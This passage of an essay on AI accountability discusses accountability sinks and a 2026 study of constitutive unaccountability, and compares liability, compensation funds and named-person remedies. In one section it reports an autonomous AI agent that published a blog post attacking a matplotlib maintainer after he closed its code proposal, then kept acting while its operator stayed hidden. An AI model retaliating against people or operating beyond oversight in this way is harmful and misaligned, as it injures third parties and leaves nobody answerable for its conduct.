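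In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and ordered each to pay €225,000, the maximum fine. Airbus (2026) said it would appeal, noting that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutors' own submissions. A forum can therefore move blame away from human operators, but here it took almost 17 years, and the pilots could never give their side.

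AIhub adds that the people in a crumple zone do work that nobody notices. A pharmacist who corrects the dosing system's mistakes every night makes the system look reliable, and she may take the blame for the one mistake she misses.

An accountability sink makes blame disappear instead of leaving it with an operator. The term comes from Dan Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm, whose structure absorbs blame so that nobody can tell who should answer. Suppose the patient's family rings the hospital to ask why it cancelled his scan. The receptionist can only read out a priority score from her screen. The score follows a policy written by a committee that has since disbanded. Everyone the family reaches can honestly say they didn't decide anything.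 The hospital could still answer if it gave a manager the job of reviewing such complaints and the power to change the policy.

### A visible agent and a missing operator

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a programmer, and for a time nobody could find the person who ran the agent. The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor change to make the code faster. The proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused him of gatekeeping and quotes its complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors."

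The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model carry out long tasks with little supervision. It had a blog, accounts on X and the code-sharing site GitHub, and a profile describing it as "a scientific coding specialist". OpenClaw's default template encourages this kind of persona and includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". Nguyen and colleagues report that the operator remained unidentifiable for over a week. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its blog. The agent posted an apology, then immediately went on submitting code to other projects.

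The operator eventually came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the episode a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects. He said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared, and he apologised to Shambaugh. This is his own account, so some caution is sensible. 404 Media points out that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, clearly came from people pretending to be agents.

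If the operator is telling the truth, he cannot give reasons for the post. He can explain his own conduct in letting an agent publish under a human-looking identity without checking what it wrote. But as long as he stays anonymous, a forum can do little to make him answer further questions.

### Unaccountability that effort cannot remove

Nguyen and colleagues use this incident to illustrate their theory that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try. They argue that researchers have instead treated failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards and audits could remove. Drawing on Searle's idea of institutional status, they call unaccountability constitutive when the accountability relation has "nothing to attach to" because nobody is available who could justify the conduct, submit to judgment and face consequences.

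To find the conditions that produce such arrangements, they searched a database of academic publications and found 472 results. After screening these and following up citations, they selected 15 papers for close analysis. They also reanalysed 27 interviews from a wider project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had a technical perspective, seven had a legal one, and seven worked on the social side of technology. They sorted 315 passages from the papers and 248 from the interviews into 20 themes and grouped those into nine categories.

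They place each theme on a scale of how achievable accountability is. Accountability is practically achievable if existing measures are enough, for example if a firm only has to make clear who is in charge. It is theoretically achievable if people would have to change the existing arrangements, perhaps with new liability rules that powerful companies would resist. It is conceptually unachievable if no arrangement could work, because every candidate lacks the necessary capacities.

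| Category | Themes | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads within an organisation, across several organisations, or through agents that create further agents; powerful firms escape the rules | Within one organisation: practically achievable. The rest: theoretically |
| Sanction incapacity | The actor is not a legal person, or not a natural person; people simply assert that nobody can sanction it | Lack of personhood: conceptually unachievable. Bare assertion: theoretically achievable |
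| Regulatory gap | Rules are missing, fragmented or unclear; practitioners do not know the standards | Missing or fragmented rules: conceptually unachievable. The rest: theoretically achievable |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain the system's decisions, or trace a harm to its source | Explaining: practically achievable. Tracing: theoretically |
| Moral incapacity | The actor lacks capacities such as remorse | Conceptually unachievable |
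| Temporal rationalisation | The system is too fast or complex to oversee; oversight decays as staff and software change | Theoretically achievable |
| Accountability displacement | Actors deflect blame; people defer to the system, or treat it as human; the person in charge lacks authority | Lack of authority: practically achievable. The rest: partly practically, partly theoretically |
| Ideological rationalisation | People present AI as inevitable or ungovernable | Theoretically achievable |
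| Economic-driven prioritisation | Profit and speed come before accountability | Theoretically achievable |

The researchers also found eight links between categories. For example, companies that compete by keeping their models secret make it harder for outsiders to explain what a system did. Two themes came only from the interviews: practitioners' ignorance of the standards that apply to them, and the claim that nobody can sanction an AI system.

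To show how people might use the framework, Nguyen and colleagues turned its 20 themes into questions and applied them to OpenClaw, using the software's documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis. They detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The exceptions were people deferring to the system's judgment, claims that the system was too complex to govern, and pressure for profit.

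### Are these failures really constitutive?

The study classifies only three of its 20 themes as wholly conceptually unachievable, and a fourth as partly so. The others are obstacles, though some are very hard to remove. Nguyen and colleagues can call these obstacles constitutive only because they ask what effort could achieve while the arrangement stays the same. But almost any obstacle is insurmountable on those terms. The board can't identify who approved the dose while the hospital keeps its shared login, which is a reason to get rid of it. It is also odd to call accountability conceptually unachievable where no regulation exists yet, since a parliament can pass one.

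The three remaining themes concern what AI systems lack. The study assumes these incapacities, since neither the papers nor the interviews tested any system. One interviewee said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail", which is true but does not show that an algorithm cannot answer a question. Nguyen and colleagues mention remorse and the experience of punishment, but a company can answer for its decisions without either. Better grounds for doubting that current AI agents can fill the role include evidence that their stated reasons can be unreliable and that one running copy cannot make commitments for the others. Better engineering might change both. The study claims that moral incapacity is not a temporary limitation. This may be right about remorse, but the study has not shown that an agent incapable of remorse cannot answer for its decisions.

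Even if no AI agent can answer for what it does, someone else may be able to. The agent in the Medicare breach had the same limitations, and OpenAI still sent an executive to explain the company's conduct. The agent in the Matplotlib attack had an operator all along, but for over a week nobody could identify him. Registering agents to their operators would have helped.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that a "responsibility gap" opens as computers become more complex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the less people can control a system, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Even if he is right about blame, people can still answer for deploying a system they could not control.

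A clearer constitutive failure would arise if the operator had died after paying for ten years of server time and his agent had kept writing posts. Nobody could then explain why he had set it up as he did, and no reform could bring him to a hearing. The company that owned the server could still answer for leaving the agent running after people complained. So there may be nobody who can answer for one decision even when someone can answer for a closely related one.

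The score of 17 out of 20 is hard to interpret, though it sounds alarming. The questions about legal personhood, natural personhood and the capacity to learn from consequences would flag a problem even in an infusion pump. Nguyen and colleagues also don't seem to answer the question of whether the actor is a legal person, replying instead that nobody invoked or considered a legal remedy. They acknowledge that they chose the most autonomous publicly documented agent system, so the high score may partly reflect that choice.

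A single case can show that the questions are usable and that default settings can leave an agent more visible than its operator. But to learn how common such arrangements are, or whether a high score predicts that nobody will answer for what happened, researchers would have to apply the questions to cases in which someone did answer, including the Medicare breach.

The study is more persuasive about what to do when a party can't answer. Nguyen and colleagues say that people can then only relocate accountability, for instance by making a human liable regardless of fault, or contain the problem by restricting the system's use. In practice, a forum may waste its time questioning an agent and never get to the people behind it.

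### What can take the place of an answer

After the pharmacist's stroke, a guardian could represent her before the board. He could present the log, challenge the evidence and argue that the dose was right, but he could not learn from the board's criticism on her behalf, or say why she approved the dose unless she had left a record. A representative is therefore better at protecting someone's interests than at explaining that person's decisions. English courts accept a similar limit when a defendant is unfit to stand trial. They establish what she did but do not convict her.

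Liability can make someone pay for a harm even when nobody can answer for it. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong an employee commits at work. Under strict liability, a party pays for a harm whether or not anybody was careless. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms that involve many hands, because victims would otherwise bear the cost as bad luck. Strict liability also gives those best placed to prevent a harm a reason to take great care. But a hospital that must pay regardless has less reason to defend its conduct in court, and the family may be compensated without learning why the dose changed.

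Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, thinks such payments can mean more than this. She argues that people who use technology to replace the care they owe others, as with driverless cars, commit a distinct kind of wrong even if the technology is efficient and carries little risk, and that strict liability identifies that wrong. If she is right, making the hospital pay would also be a judgment on its decision to hand dosing over to a machine. That judgment is harder to accept if the machine makes fewer mistakes than pharmacists, since many patients would consider safer dosing better care.

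A hospital could also name one person to answer for the system. This works only if she can read the logs, can stop the system and has time to check it. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft even though computers now control much of the flight, and Elish uses this to show how responsibility can stay with one person while control is shared. The named person would answer for her supervision, but she could explain the system's own processing only as far as the engineers had reconstructed it.

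A compensation fund can pay a patient even if nobody discovers who or what caused the injury. New Zealand has run such a scheme nationally since 1974. It covers accidental injuries without requiring proof of fault, and in exchange people give up most rights to sue for them. The injured person deals with the fund, and nobody has to explain the accident to her. New Zealand also has a separate commissioner who can investigate complaints about health care, so a country can have both a compensation fund and a forum for accountability.

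Finally, the hospital could bar the system from changing doses. This would prevent further harms of the same kind, but the hospital would lose whatever the system did well, and the family would still learn nothing about the harm that had already happened. A milder rule would require a pharmacist to approve each change. If she had to approve four hundred a night, though, she would become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

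For each of these substitutes, the table shows what remains of the relation to the party whose conduct caused the harm. The entries are for cases where the named person has real authority.

| Element | Representative | Vicarious or strict liability | Named person | Compensation fund | Barring the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relationship | Kept, through the representative | Moved to whoever must pay | Moved to the named person | Given up; the patient deals with the fund | Given up |
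| 2. Obligation to come forward | Kept, by the representative | Partly kept: the payer must respond to the claim | Kept | Given up | Given up |
| 3. Explaining and justifying | Partly kept: facts and arguments, but rarely the actor's reasons | Mostly given up under strict liability | Kept for supervision | Given up | Given up |
| 4. Own conduct | Kept as the subject, but second-hand | Partly kept: strict liability may concern the choice to run the risk | Partly kept: supervision only | Given up | Given up |
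| 5. Questions | Partly kept | Partly kept: mainly about cause and loss | Kept | Given up | Given up |
| 6. Judgment | Partly kept: the actor may not understand it | Partly kept: who must pay, and sometimes who was at fault | Kept | Given up | Judges the activity, not the actor |
| 7. Consequences | Kept, where they can fairly reach the actor | Kept, as payment | Kept | Given up, unless those who cause more harm pay more into the fund | Partly kept: the hospital loses the use of the system |

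The hospital can combine several of these measures. It could accept strict liability for the patient's costs, put a senior pharmacist in charge of the system, and stop the system from changing doses of blood thinners while she is off duty. She could then tell the family why the hospital had trusted the system, what she had checked and what she would change. If the engineers could not reconstruct why the system had halved this patient's dose, she would have to tell the family that too.
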